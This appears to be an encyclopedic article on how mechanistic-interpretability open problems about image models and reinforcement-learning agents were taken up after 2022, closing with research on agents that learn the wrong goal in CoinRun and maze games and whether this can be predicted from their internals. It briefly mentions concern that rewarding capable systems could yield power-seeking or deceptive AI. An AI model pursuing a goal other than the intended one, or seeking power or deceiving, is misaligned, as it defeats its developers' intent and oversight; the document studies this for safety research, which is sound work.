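# Neglect of image-model and reinforcement-learning problems in mechanistic interpretability after 2022

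## Which image and reinforcement-learning problems were posed in 2022?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research in which people try to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. They test an explanation by interfering with those computations and seeing what changes. Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up a network, so nobody knows at the outset what any of them is for. Researchers still sometimes find a recognisable algorithm. For example, Neel Nanda found that a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) turned each number into a rotation and added by combining rotations.

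On 28 December 2022 Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), a series of posts for people who wanted to enter the field. Filan (2023), who interviewed him for a podcast at about that time, introduced him as an independent researcher who had earlier worked at the AI company Anthropic on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the problems concerned language models, or toy networks that might help explain them. Forty concerned image models or reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Researchers took up those forty much less often than the rest.

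### Basic concepts

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on images. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations, which are the numbers a layer's neurons output for a given input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a family of curve features in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Each is a neuron that responds to curves at a particular angle. A circuit is a set of connected features and the weights between them. In the same network, a neuron for cars takes its input from features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part.

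Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron makes every circuit it belongs to hard to interpret. Many researchers now address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the dictionary as overcomplete, meaning that it has more entries than the layer has dimensions, so "cat face" and "car front" might get separate entries even if they shared one neuron in the original network.

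Convolutional networks, the older type of image network, apply the same small grid of weights, called a filter, to every part of a picture. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of activations with one value per image position. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, found channels that detect coins or buzzsaws in a network that plays the platform game CoinRun. This network is a policy network, which maps what an agent observes to probabilities over its next actions. It takes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs probabilities for nine actions, along with an estimate of future reward.

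Researchers often test whether a network represents something by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the network's activations as its input. For example, a probe might use a chess network's activations to predict whether a king is in check. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the method as three runs of the network, typically one on each of two similar inputs and then a repeat of one of them with some activations copied in from the other. For instance, a language model might complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", and "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" with "John". If copying one layer's activations from the second run into the first changes the answer to "John", that layer carries information about who is giving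 the milk.

### The list and its ratings

Nanda chose concrete problems that he thought would be easiest for a beginner to make progress on. Jay Bailey then put them into a public spreadsheet, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He explained in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* that he wanted people to be able to scan for a problem they liked and avoid duplicating one another's work. The spreadsheet has nine categories and 339 entries, well over the 200 in Nanda's title.

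| Category | Entries | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | Language models of one to four layers |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | Circuits in real language models such as GPT-2 Small |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | Small networks that do tasks such as addition |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | 45 | How networks store more features than they have dimensions |
| Training dynamics | 38 | What changes inside a network as it trains |
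| Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | New methods, and cases where existing ones break |
| Image models | 18 | Classifiers, CLIP and image generators |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | Agents, and language models that learn from human feedback |
| Learned features in language models | 63 | What individual neurons respond to |

Each problem has a difficulty rating from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner, after some preparation, between a few days and two weeks. A B problem is still approachable for a beginner but is a substantial project that takes at least several weeks. C problems are harder or vaguer. Nanda thought one could easily fill a two- or three-month internship, and he advised people just starting out not to choose them. A D problem is an ambitious idea in rough outline, and whoever takes it on must first work out what the project is. A range such as B–C means that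 the problem has an easy and a hard version, or a lot of room for depth. Nanda called all of this "very rough subjective guesses". He also starred the problems that excited him.

Where the posts give a problem a range of difficulty letters, the tracker gives a single letter, usually the harder one. None of the forty image and reinforcement-learning problems is an A in the tracker, though two of them, 7.9 and 8.22, have ranges in the posts that begin at A. The image problems are eight Bs, nine Cs and a D, and the reinforcement-learning problems are seven Bs, ten Cs and five Ds. Of the other 299 entries, 64 are As, and every other category has at least three. Nanda added that a B in reinforcement learning was probably harder than a B elsewhere, and that the subject was plausibly a bad place for a newcomer to start. Beginners therefore had few easy first projects in these two categories. Nanda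 was still enthusiastic about many of the problems and starred 31 of the forty.

Sparse autoencoders are not on the list. In a July 2024 note, Nanda called the series fairly out of date and gave their absence as his example.

### The eighteen image problems

Nanda wrote at the start of *200 COP in MI: Image Model Interpretability* that "My area of expertise is language model interpretability, not image models", and he expected to have made errors and missed good problems. He guessed that an extra hour of work was better spent on language models, but he hoped that image models would show how general the field's findings were. He asked how much interpretability work would be wasted if AI developers abandoned the transformer for another architecture, and whether different networks learn the same circuits, so that understanding one makes the next easier. He also asked which techniques would generalise,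 and how a model maps pictures and text into one shared internal space. The evidence for shared circuits was thin. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four image networks, but they described their case for universality as anecdotal.

Problems 7.1 to 7.3 are to reverse-engineer a ResNet (a convolutional network in which each block adds its output to a running total), a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt (which combines ideas from both). For 7.1, Nanda suggested starting by downloading an open-source ResNet and applying feature visualisation to it. This means starting from a noise image and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make a chosen neuron more active, until the image shows what the neuron responds to. For the vision transformer, he also suggested plotting which parts of the image the attention heads in the first layers attend to, and measuring how much each neuron in the last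 layer adds to each class's score.

A second group, 7.4 to 7.9, extends the work on InceptionV1. Each curve detector in that network takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each through a five-by-five grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors share an orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. A person can therefore write such grids by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did so in *Curve Circuits* (2021), and their artificial neurons responded much like the learned ones to synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations. Problem 7.4 is to find out whether hand-written detectors can also handle colour, and how much of the original performance remains when they replace the learned ones.

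The remaining problems in that group are looser. Nanda asked whether other early circuits can be hand-coded (7.5) and how the published account of the curve circuit would hold up under causal scrubbing (7.6). Causal scrubbing, a test from the research group Redwood, replaces every activation that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. He rated 7.6 a D because it is hard to make two images that differ in only one controlled respect. Problem 7.7 is a search for neuron families in late layers. The early curve detectors come in eight orientations, so understanding one means understanding the other seven, and detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs form a similar pair. The late layers might hold families with a more conceptual symmetry. Problem 7.8 concerns polysemantic neurons, and 7.9 involves browsing the weights for recurring patterns.

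Problems 7.10 to 7.13 concern CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Earlier work had found abstract neurons in it, including one that responds both to pictures of Donald Trump and to MAGA hats. How CLIP computes such neurons was largely unknown. The natural starting point is 7.10, which involves picking a neuron with a clear meaning, listing the weights that connect it to the previous layer, and checking whether a few large weights dominate and whether the neurons behind them represent plausible parts of that meaning. Nanda also wanted a circuit in CLIP worked out as rigorously as the curve circuit (7.11), an account of the attention heads on the image side (7.12), and a better way to generate the text that most activates a neuron (7.13).

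Two problems, 7.14 and 7.15, stand on their own. Problem 7.14 involves training InceptionV1 from scratch, saving checkpoints, and measuring at each one how strongly the neurons that become curve detectors respond to curves. A sudden jump would match earlier findings that some circuits in language models form abruptly. Problem 7.15, stated in a single line, is whether activation patching works on Inception. One could run the model on two photographs that differ in one object, copy a layer's activations from one run into the other, and check whether the predicted class changes to match. The difficulty Nanda foresaw for 7.6 applies here too, because photographs have no equivalent of swapping one name for another.

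The last three problems concern diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Two of them are whether feature visualisation gives anything legible on these models' neurons (7.16) and whether different circuits operate at different noise levels (7.18). The most concrete, 7.17, is to find neurons that represent an artistic style. A researcher could give the model the same prompt with and without "in the style of Thomas Kinkade", look for neurons that are active only when the phrase is present, then switch them off and see whether the style disappears.

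### The twenty-two reinforcement-learning problems

Nanda was even less confident about agents. In *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* he described his views as "fairly uninformed takes" and said he didn't know whether the work was tractable because he had seen so little of it. He asked whether an agent learns a model of its environment or only rules of thumb, whether it reasons about its own future actions and what a circuit for that would look like, whether it represents a goal internally, and whether it ever simulates other agents. He thought that human-level AI would quite likely involve reinforcement learning, and that rewarding a very capable system for creative solutions was a likely way to produce one that seeks power or deceives people. Most arguments about such dangers rested on speculation or outward behaviour, and he wanted to ground them in what happens inside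 the system.

The problem numbers below come from the tracker. Nanda left one problem in his post unnumbered, so from 8.9 onwards the post's numbers are one lower than the tracker's.

Problems 8.1 to 8.4 concern players in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Tom McGrath and colleagues had used linear probes to show that many human chess concepts are present in its network. Problem 8.1 is to repeat part of their work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart, beginning with non-negative matrix factorisation. This method takes one layer's activations over many positions and arranges them as a table *A*, with a row for every square of every position and a column for every channel. It then approximates *A* by a product *WH* of two much smaller tables without negative entries. Each row of *H* is a recurring combination of channels, and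 *W* records where on the board each combination is strong. The researcher then examines those places to find what they have in common. Hilton and colleagues had used the same procedure on CoinRun. The other three problems are to try it on a Go player (8.2), to train and study a miniature AlphaZero on a game such as noughts and crosses (8.3), and to find out how the network computes any one feature (8.4).

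Goal misgeneralisation (8.5 to 8.7) occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. The general task (8.5) is to explain one published case by examining the network's internals. For a first attempt (8.6), Nanda recommended two tiny networks from a paper by Shah and colleagues, Tree Gridworld and Monster Gridworld. In the first, the agent cuts down trees faster than they can regrow. CoinRun (8.7) is harder. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, their agent still ran to the end and otherwise played correctly. The problem is to predict this behaviour from the network before anyone moves the coin. Hilton and colleagues had released the weights of their own CoinRun agent and located its object detectors in the third of its five convolutional layers. They had also noted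 that every level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so the network's estimate of success could depend on the two in many different proportions. One could begin by measuring how much each contributes to the probability of moving right.

The agents in problems 8.8 to 8.10 are transformers. A decision transformer learns from records of past play to predict the next action, given a target reward and the moves so far. Nanda asked what the methods for language models would reveal in one (8.8), and proposed studying a one-layer version that finds shortest paths in a graph (8.9). That project would start by generating random walks on a small graph, marking each step with the reward still to come, and training the network to predict the next node. The researcher would then request the highest reward and inspect which earlier entries the attention heads draw on. The models in 8.10 come from work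 on "algorithm distillation" and produce sensible next moves in an unfamiliar task using only a history of moves in that task.

The next four problems, 8.11 to 8.14, are about language models that developers adjust using human ratings of their answers. Nanda proposed comparing such a model, then forthcoming from the group CarperAI, with an ordinary one (8.11), looking in it for circuits that plan ahead (8.12), and studying its reward model, the network that stands in for the human raters (8.13). A researcher can start on 8.13 just by entering texts, changing one thing at a time, and reading the scores. Problem 8.14 involves training a toy version with one or two layers, using a larger language model to supply the ratings.

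Only one problem, 8.15, is specifically about planning in agents, and Nanda gave it no star. Guez and colleagues had trained agents by model-free reinforcement learning, that is, without an explicit model of how the environment changes, and had reported signs that the agents planned anyway. The task is to train a small model-free agent and look inside it for evidence of whether it plans. One way to start would be to train a probe to predict the agent's later moves from its current activations.

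The remaining seven problems involve small agents that a student could train at home. Three use policy gradients, methods that make an action more probable when it has led to more reward, on a gridworld (8.16), a task from the OpenAI Gym collection (8.17) or an Atari game such as Pong (8.18). For all three, Nanda advised training the smallest network that works and finding two nearly identical situations in which it acts differently, since patching between them isolates the part of the network responsible for the difference. Three others are to repeat the exercise with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action (8.19), to follow an agent through its training (8.21), and to choose a different agent to study (8.22). Problem 8.20 is to train a second network to copy the agent's outputs and then reverse-engineer the copy. Nanda guessed that the copy would be cleaner, because an agent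 that learns by reward keeps "vestigial organs", circuits that helped early in training but no longer do anything useful.

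## How much less follow-up did they receive?

Forty of the 339 entries on Nanda's list, or 12%, concern image models or agents. If people had chosen problems without regard to subject, about the same share of their projects would have concerned them. The tracker is the obvious place to check this, because it has one column for finished work and another for people who have started. Anyone who took up a problem could leave a comment with a name and date, which the owner would approve.

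### The tracker's entries

Bailey's original tracker is a Google sheet, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. A volunteer called Kunvar copied it to the document service Coda under the title *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

In the archived text of the Coda copy, 12 of the 339 rows name someone. One is among the forty rows on image models and reinforcement learning (2.5%), and eleven are among the 299 on other subjects (3.7%). At the rate of the other rows, the forty would have one or two names, so this version shows no meaningful gap. Five of the eleven rows name Kunvar, who took up several questions about toy models in April and May 2023. Without those five, the rate for the other rows is 2%, below the rate for the forty.

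Problem 8.10, on transformers that learn a new task from a history of moves in it, is the only one of the forty with a name beside it. In April 2023, Victor Levoso wrote that he and others were reimplementing algorithm distillation to attempt the problem, and he shared a Discord channel for the project. The column for finished work is empty.

The Coda text understates what people did, though, because it has lost its hyperlinks, and a row that held only a link to a paper now looks blank. The archived Google sheet keeps its links but ends at problem 4.4, before the first image problem. Of the 98 rows that both versions cover, 28 have entries in the Google sheet and 7 have entries in the Coda text. The entries missing from the Coda text include an explanation of how transformers add numbers (2.37) and the code for a project on sorting lists (3.1). Image and reinforcement-learning problems may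 have lost entries in the same way, so a blank row there is weak evidence that nobody worked on the problem.

The Google sheet is more useful as evidence of which problems people chose. One of the 23 problems on toy language models has an entry, compared with 11 of the 38 on circuits in real language models and 13 of the 33 on small algorithmic tasks. So even problems about language models could attract almost nobody. Difficulty seems to have mattered at least as much as subject. Of the 98 rows, 18 have an A rating or a range that begins at A, and 11 of those have entries, including six of the seven beginner exercises on tasks such as sorting a list. Only 17 of the 80 harder problems (21%) have entries.

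That lower figure is the fairer standard for the forty problems, since hardly any of them were meant for beginners. At that rate, we would expect about eight entries. With numbers this small, five or six would not be unusual, and even with a complete tracker, readers could easily mistake the effect of difficulty for a lack of interest in the subject.

Some rows in the tracker link to a paper, while others hold only a name, an email address and a date, the latest from May 2025, so an entry does not always indicate published work. Some published work was also never entered in the tracker. Problem 3.20 is to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT, a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Its row is blank in both versions, although Nanda himself published a paper on that model in 2023 with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg. Researchers who publish papers probably had little reason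 to comment on a spreadsheet that served mainly to help newcomers find projects.

### What happened to each of the forty

Looking for published answers to each problem is a better test than using the tracker. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview based on its author's thesis reading, includes several of the relevant works on agents. Mini and colleagues (2023) found a representation of the goal inside a maze-solving agent. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that a chess network computes features of future moves. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) looked for human chess concepts in Leela, Haoxing Du (2023) studied how a Go network processes ladders (long forced sequences in which one player chases the other's stones), and Bloom and Colognese (2023) examined a decision transformer. For image models, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) split CLIP's representation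 of an image into parts that they could describe in words, and Gandikota and colleagues (2023) erased chosen concepts from diffusion models.

In the table, a result is substantial if it answers the problem's main question, and partial if it answers only some of that question or rests on a weaker kind of evidence. "Superseded" means researchers pursued much the same question with a newer method or on a different model.

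| Group | Problems | Outcome | Deciding work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer image classifiers | 7.1, 7.2 | Partial | Units common to several vision models; sparse-feature methods applied to vision transformers |
| Newer image classifiers | 7.3 | No result found | |
| Circuits in InceptionV1 | 7.8, 7.9 | Partial | Sparse autoencoders that separate some polysemantic neurons; automatic tracing of circuits |
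| Circuits in InceptionV1 | 7.4–7.7 | No result found | |
| CLIP | 7.12 | Substantial | Gandelsman and colleagues on the image side's attention heads |
| CLIP | 7.10, 7.13 | Partial | Later work by the same group on single neurons |
| CLIP | 7.11 | No result found | |
| Training and patching Inception | 7.14, 7.15 | No result found | |
| Diffusion models | 7.17, 7.18 | Partial | Gandikota and colleagues on erasing concepts; sparse autoencoders applied at successive denoising steps |
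| Diffusion models | 7.16 | Superseded | Sparse autoencoders in place of feature visualisation |
| AlphaZero-style players | 8.4 | Substantial | Jenner and colleagues on look-ahead in chess |
| AlphaZero-style players | 8.1, 8.2 | Partial | Hammersborg and Strümke on chess concepts; Du on Go |
| AlphaZero-style players | 8.3 | No result found | |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 8.5 | Substantial | Mini and colleagues on the maze agent |
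| Goal misgeneralisation | 8.6, 8.7 | No result found | |
| Transformer agents | 8.8 | Partial | Bloom and Colognese on a decision transformer |
| Transformer agents | 8.9, 8.10 | No result found | For 8.10, only the project in the tracker |
| Models adjusted by human ratings | 8.13 | Partial | Sparse autoencoders used to study what such models learn about reward |
| Models adjusted by human ratings | 8.11, 8.12, 8.14 | Superseded | Similar questions asked of other language models |
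| Planning | 8.15 | Substantial | Probes and interventions on an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban |
| Small agents | 8.16, 8.21, 8.22 | Partial | The maze agent; the Sokoban agent during training; explanations in words built from probes |
| Small agents | 8.17–8.20 | No result found | |

By this count, four problems have a substantial result, fifteen have a partial one, newer work has overtaken four, and seventeen have no visible result. The last category is the least certain, because a student can spend a month on a small Atari agent and write up the findings in a notebook that is hard to find. The line between partial and substantial is also a matter of judgement. Someone who wanted a full circuit for every claim would move one or two problems from substantial to partial.

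All four substantial results answer problems rated C or D, while six of the fifteen B problems have no result at all. In the Google sheet, by contrast, the easiest problems had the most entries. Nanda wrote the small-agent problems with students in mind, but four of those seven have no result. The one specific problem about planning, which he did not star, has one of the fullest answers. The most likely explanation is that the follow-up came mostly from experienced researchers pursuing their own questions, some of whom may never have consulted the list.

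The table shows that a good part of the forty problems went unanswered. To establish that they received *less* follow-up than the other 299, someone would have to check those in the same way. Many of the 299 are small, such as finding a neuron that responds to some piece of Python syntax, and a literature search would probably find nothing on a large number of those too.

### Workshops and field reviews

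Conference programmes are a more direct measure of where researchers put their effort, though the available figures are coarse. The first of three workshops on mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML (2024), a large machine-learning conference, and accepted 93 papers. The organisers, including Nanda, gave prizes or honourable mentions to five. Three of the five titles mention language models, and none mentions an image model or an agent trained by reward. The other two papers present general methods or arguments. But five papers chosen for their quality are a poor sample of the 93, and the total is not broken down by type of model.

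The organisers' call for papers is better evidence. One of its eleven discussion topics begins, "Much current mechanistic interpretability work focuses on LLMs". The organisers then ask how well the findings carry over to vision, audio, video, protein folding and reinforcement learning. They cite 2021 work on curve detectors for vision and the 2020 CoinRun study for reinforcement learning. Both are older than Nanda's list, but the organisers, who were well placed to know the field, still used them as examples eighteen months after he published it.

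Attendance has grown since. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third workshop, at ICML 2026, reports that the second drew more than 600 people at NeurIPS 2025. Its programme centres on a dispute between pragmatic and ambitious approaches to the field. Neither the attendance figure nor that theme shows the balance between language models and other networks.

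Computer-vision researchers noticed the imbalance too. In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, Tamar Rott Shaham, Yossi Gandelsman and their co-organisers wrote that existing interpretability workshops were mostly about language models and that the community studying vision models was smaller. They also knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a computer-vision conference. Their description needs some discounting because they wanted support for a new workshop and so had a reason to stress the gap. But it agrees with what the organisers at ICML, who had no such motive, had written.

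The workshop went ahead at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, with the same complaint that the approach "remains underutilized in computer vision". Its 2026 successor, CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work*, widened the subject from mechanistic analysis to the scientific study of vision models in general. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for the 2025 edition of that workshop, which covers the interpretation of language models. The count shows how well established the subject is on the language side, but it can't be used to calculate a ratio between the two fields because the vision workshops had different rules and lengths.

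*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a long review published in January 2025 by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and 27 others, including Nanda and McGrath. It says that most research up to then had dealt with just three families of models, one of which was convolutional image models. A few lines later it says that the "overwhelming majority" of research is about transformers. The dates of the papers it cites on convolutional networks, 2009, 2016 and 2020, help reconcile the two statements. On this evidence, image classifiers received a great deal of attention for a decade and then lost it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning were not among the three families.

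Sharkey and colleagues' review also discusses using interpretability to learn new things about the world from a trained network. Only one of the four applications they describe involves a language model. Another draws chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaches them to grandmasters, and the other two use convolutional networks on photographs of defendants and images of immune cells. Image models and game players evidently remained useful to people who wanted to learn about chess or cells, even while researchers interested in the networks themselves were studying other kinds of models.

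Little had changed by mid-2026. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on transformers and say that researchers developed and tested the methods they survey mostly on language models. They describe large-scale studies of features and circuits in modern convolutional networks as "limited" and mechanistic understanding of diffusion models as "lacking", though they note that work on diffusion models has begun. Their section on models beyond the language transformer covers convolutional, recurrent and diffusion networks but has no entry on agents. They mention chess and Go only in the introduction, as tasks in which a network might find solutions its developers had not foreseen.

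A survey of transformers will contain little about other models, so the space that Barez and colleagues give to each type of model is weak evidence of neglect. Their explicit judgements that some areas are thinly researched are stronger evidence. But both reviews sort research by architecture, whereas Nanda sorted his problems by what the network does, so their categories don't match his. At least nine of his forty problems concern transformers, so a field that studied only transformers could still answer them. These cover the vision transformer, the attention heads in CLIP, three kinds of transformer agent and, in four problems, models adjusted by human ratings.

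### The literatures next door

All the evidence so far comes from people who call their work mechanistic interpretability, or who would like more of it in their own field. Others had been trying to explain image models and agents for years under different names. Barez and colleagues observe that the early studies of networks' internals came from separate communities, including language processing and computer vision. These communities sometimes used similar techniques, but people often treated their work as separate lines of research.

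Researchers on the vision side of that divide were busy after 2022. Twelve of the 21 items in the bibliography of Manifund's workshop proposal date from 2023 or 2024. The bibliography includes the work on CLIP and on erasing concepts from diffusion models, as well as a search for units that recur across different vision networks. That search, presented at a computer-vision conference, bears on Nanda's question about whether separate networks learn the same things.

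Interpretability work on image models also has regular venues. The fifth workshop in a series on explaining computer vision took place in June 2026, and its proceedings, CVF's *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026), include a mechanistic analysis of methods that protect images from being used to train diffusion models. In the same volume, Chatzoudis and colleagues ask whether cross-layer transcoders can stand in for the activations of a vision transformer. A transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate what part of a network computes. Researchers had developed the cross-layer kind for language models. CVF's *Explainable Computer Vision* (2025), from a separate workshop, includes a paper that uses mechanistic interpretability to diagnose why models that combine vision and language misread scenes with several elements. A count limited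 to workshops with "mechanistic interpretability" in their names would miss all of these papers.

Explainable reinforcement learning, the corresponding field for agents, is harder to compare with Nanda's list because much of it has a different aim. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* sorts the work into four families. Attribution methods produce a heat map of the parts of an observation that influenced an action. Example-based methods pick out revealing moments in an agent's behaviour, such as when it predicted an unusually low reward. Concept-based methods test, usually with linear probes, whether an agent represents a concept that a person would recognise. Mechanistic methods look for the components responsible for a behaviour.

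The overview cites about twenty studies of agents. Seven use attribution, seven are concept-based, four are example-based and only three are listed as mechanistic (one study appears under two headings). All three mechanistic studies are from 2023 or 2024, after Nanda's list. The author says the overview is incomplete, so these proportions are only a rough guide. But the author also writes that most mechanistic work had been on networks trained by supervised learning, and that researchers had probed players like AlphaZero extensively but had done much less with model-free agents.

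The apparent size of the neglect therefore depends on what counts as an explanation. Barez and colleagues call work mechanistic if it examines the inside of the network and also intervenes there to establish a cause. Most heat maps don't qualify, since they relate the input to the output and leave out the computation in between. A probe qualifies only once someone uses its results to change the agent's behaviour. This definition excludes nearly all of explainable reinforcement learning. A broader one would include it, but some of the added work would be of doubtful value. The overview cites studies in which heat maps gave misleading explanations of agents' behaviour, and recommends using them only to suggest hypotheses that other methods can check.

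Heat maps are little help in working out whether an agent plans or represents a goal, however many papers include them. The large neighbouring literature is therefore good evidence against the claim that nobody studied agents, but much weaker evidence against the claim that few people looked for the mechanisms Nanda asked about.

The same defence is stronger for image models. The academic work on CLIP and diffusion models examined and altered the networks' internals, and it supplied several of the answers in the table. However, the weight-by-weight study of convolutional classifiers did lapse, and four of the six problems that build on InceptionV1 have no result.

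"Neglect" is a fair word for how one research community divided its time, and the community's own organisers and reviewers describe it in much the same way. None of the available measures shows how large the shortfall was, and the tracker, which looks the most exact, is the least suited to measuring it. The word fits agents better than image models, because mechanistic studies of agents were scarce both in that community and in the neighbouring academic field.

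## What did the maze-solving agent reveal about goals?

Nanda wanted to know whether agents represent goals internally. The most detailed answer comes from research on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The mouse was a good subject because it often navigated competently to the wrong place, so researchers could study what in the network sent it there and whether they could redirect it.

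### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the mouse and agents for several other games. They adapted the games from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. In each experiment, an agent could do well in training by pursuing either of two goals. The team then changed the levels so that the two goals required different behaviour.

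| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze, first version | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow line is the goal | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
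| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the second maze, nothing in training showed whether the line's colour or its shape mattered, so going to the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to go to a line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in a five-by-five maze without dead ends. In mazes that small, even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so counting which object an agent reaches means little without also measuring how capable the agent is.

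In Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key for each chest but earns reward only for opening chests. When chests are plentiful, an agent that also values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that doesn't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore treats the two agents as indistinguishable in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. They can usually be told apart in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, because the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect them all. Langosco and colleagues' agent occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

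Langosco and colleagues also wanted a definition that would separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence. They took the path τ that an agent follows in the new levels and compared two explanations of it. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*. In the second, it is following a fixed rule *d* without any goal. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand (η):

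*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*_agt(τ | *R*) η_agt(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_d *p*_dev(τ | *d*) η_dev(*d*)

An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward while *p*_agt is, on average, larger than *p*_dev. The team calculated both for a small gridworld, where a lower −log *p* means a more probable path. For an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, −log *p*_agt was 14.1 and −log *p*_dev was 30, so pursuit of a goal explains its path far better. For an agent that got stuck after the team moved its starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the explanation without a goal. These calculations quickly become intractable in larger games, so in CoinRun and the mazes the diagnosis relies on watching what the agent does.

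In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and it coped with coins anywhere. But a developer would know to vary the coin's position only after noticing that the coin and the end of the level always go together. Predicting the failure from the network, which is Problem 8.7, matters most when nobody has noticed this.

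### Has anyone predicted the CoinRun failure?

Hilton and colleagues had analysed their CoinRun agent in 2020, before Langosco's team reported this failure. Besides locating its object detectors, they measured how much each one contributed to the value function, the network's estimate of future reward. Using integrated gradients, they raised a layer's activations from zero to their actual values in ten steps and measured at each step how sensitive the estimate was to each activation. They then multiplied each activation by the average sensitivity to get its share of the estimate. Coins generally had a positive share and enemies a negative one.

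They checked this account by editing the network. If *v* is the direction in activation space that represents buzzsaws, multiplying the activations by

*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ / ‖*v*‖²

removes the part that lies along *v* and leaves the rest alone. The edited agent failed because of a buzzsaw in 12.76% of 10,000 levels, up from 0.37%, and its other failures barely changed. But when the team left the network intact and made the buzzsaws invisible, the figure was 32.20%. The edited network must still have had some other way of detecting them.

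None of this work predicted what the agent would do when the coin was moved. A reader who saw that coins raised the value estimate might even have expected the agent to go after them. Langosco's team later ran the same published network on levels with the coin moved, and it ran past the coin just as their own agent had. When they repeated the attribution on those levels, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. The comparison is flawed because Hilton's network was trained on an older version of CoinRun, and the new levels differed from it in more than the coin's position. Still, it shows that an accurate description of a network on familiar levels can mislead people about unfamiliar ones.

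Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to find out what their own agent had learned instead. In this network the value estimate guides the policy's training, but the policy alone chooses the actions. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the team made the end wall permeable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent that acted on that estimate would have stopped there, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Training had apparently led the policy to move right and the value estimate to peak near the wall, so interpreting one output correctly would have been a poor guide to the other.

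No published work seems to have predicted the failure from a network's internals. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) came closest, though it studied an agent already known to fail. In its experiments, a CoinRun agent could hand control to an expert, a second agent trained with coins in random places. When the first agent handed over control based on its uncertainty about its next action, it mostly did so at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. Handing over control at random moments worked significantly better.

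Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The one that received the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the activations of the agent's penultimate layer, called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. They concluded that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the coin has little influence on one late layer. A controller may also fail to use information that is present, and nobody trained a probe to look for the coin in earlier layers, where Hilton's team had found their coin detector. Langosco and colleagues' agent also missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent unable to detect it would have, so it may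 have detected the coin to some degree.

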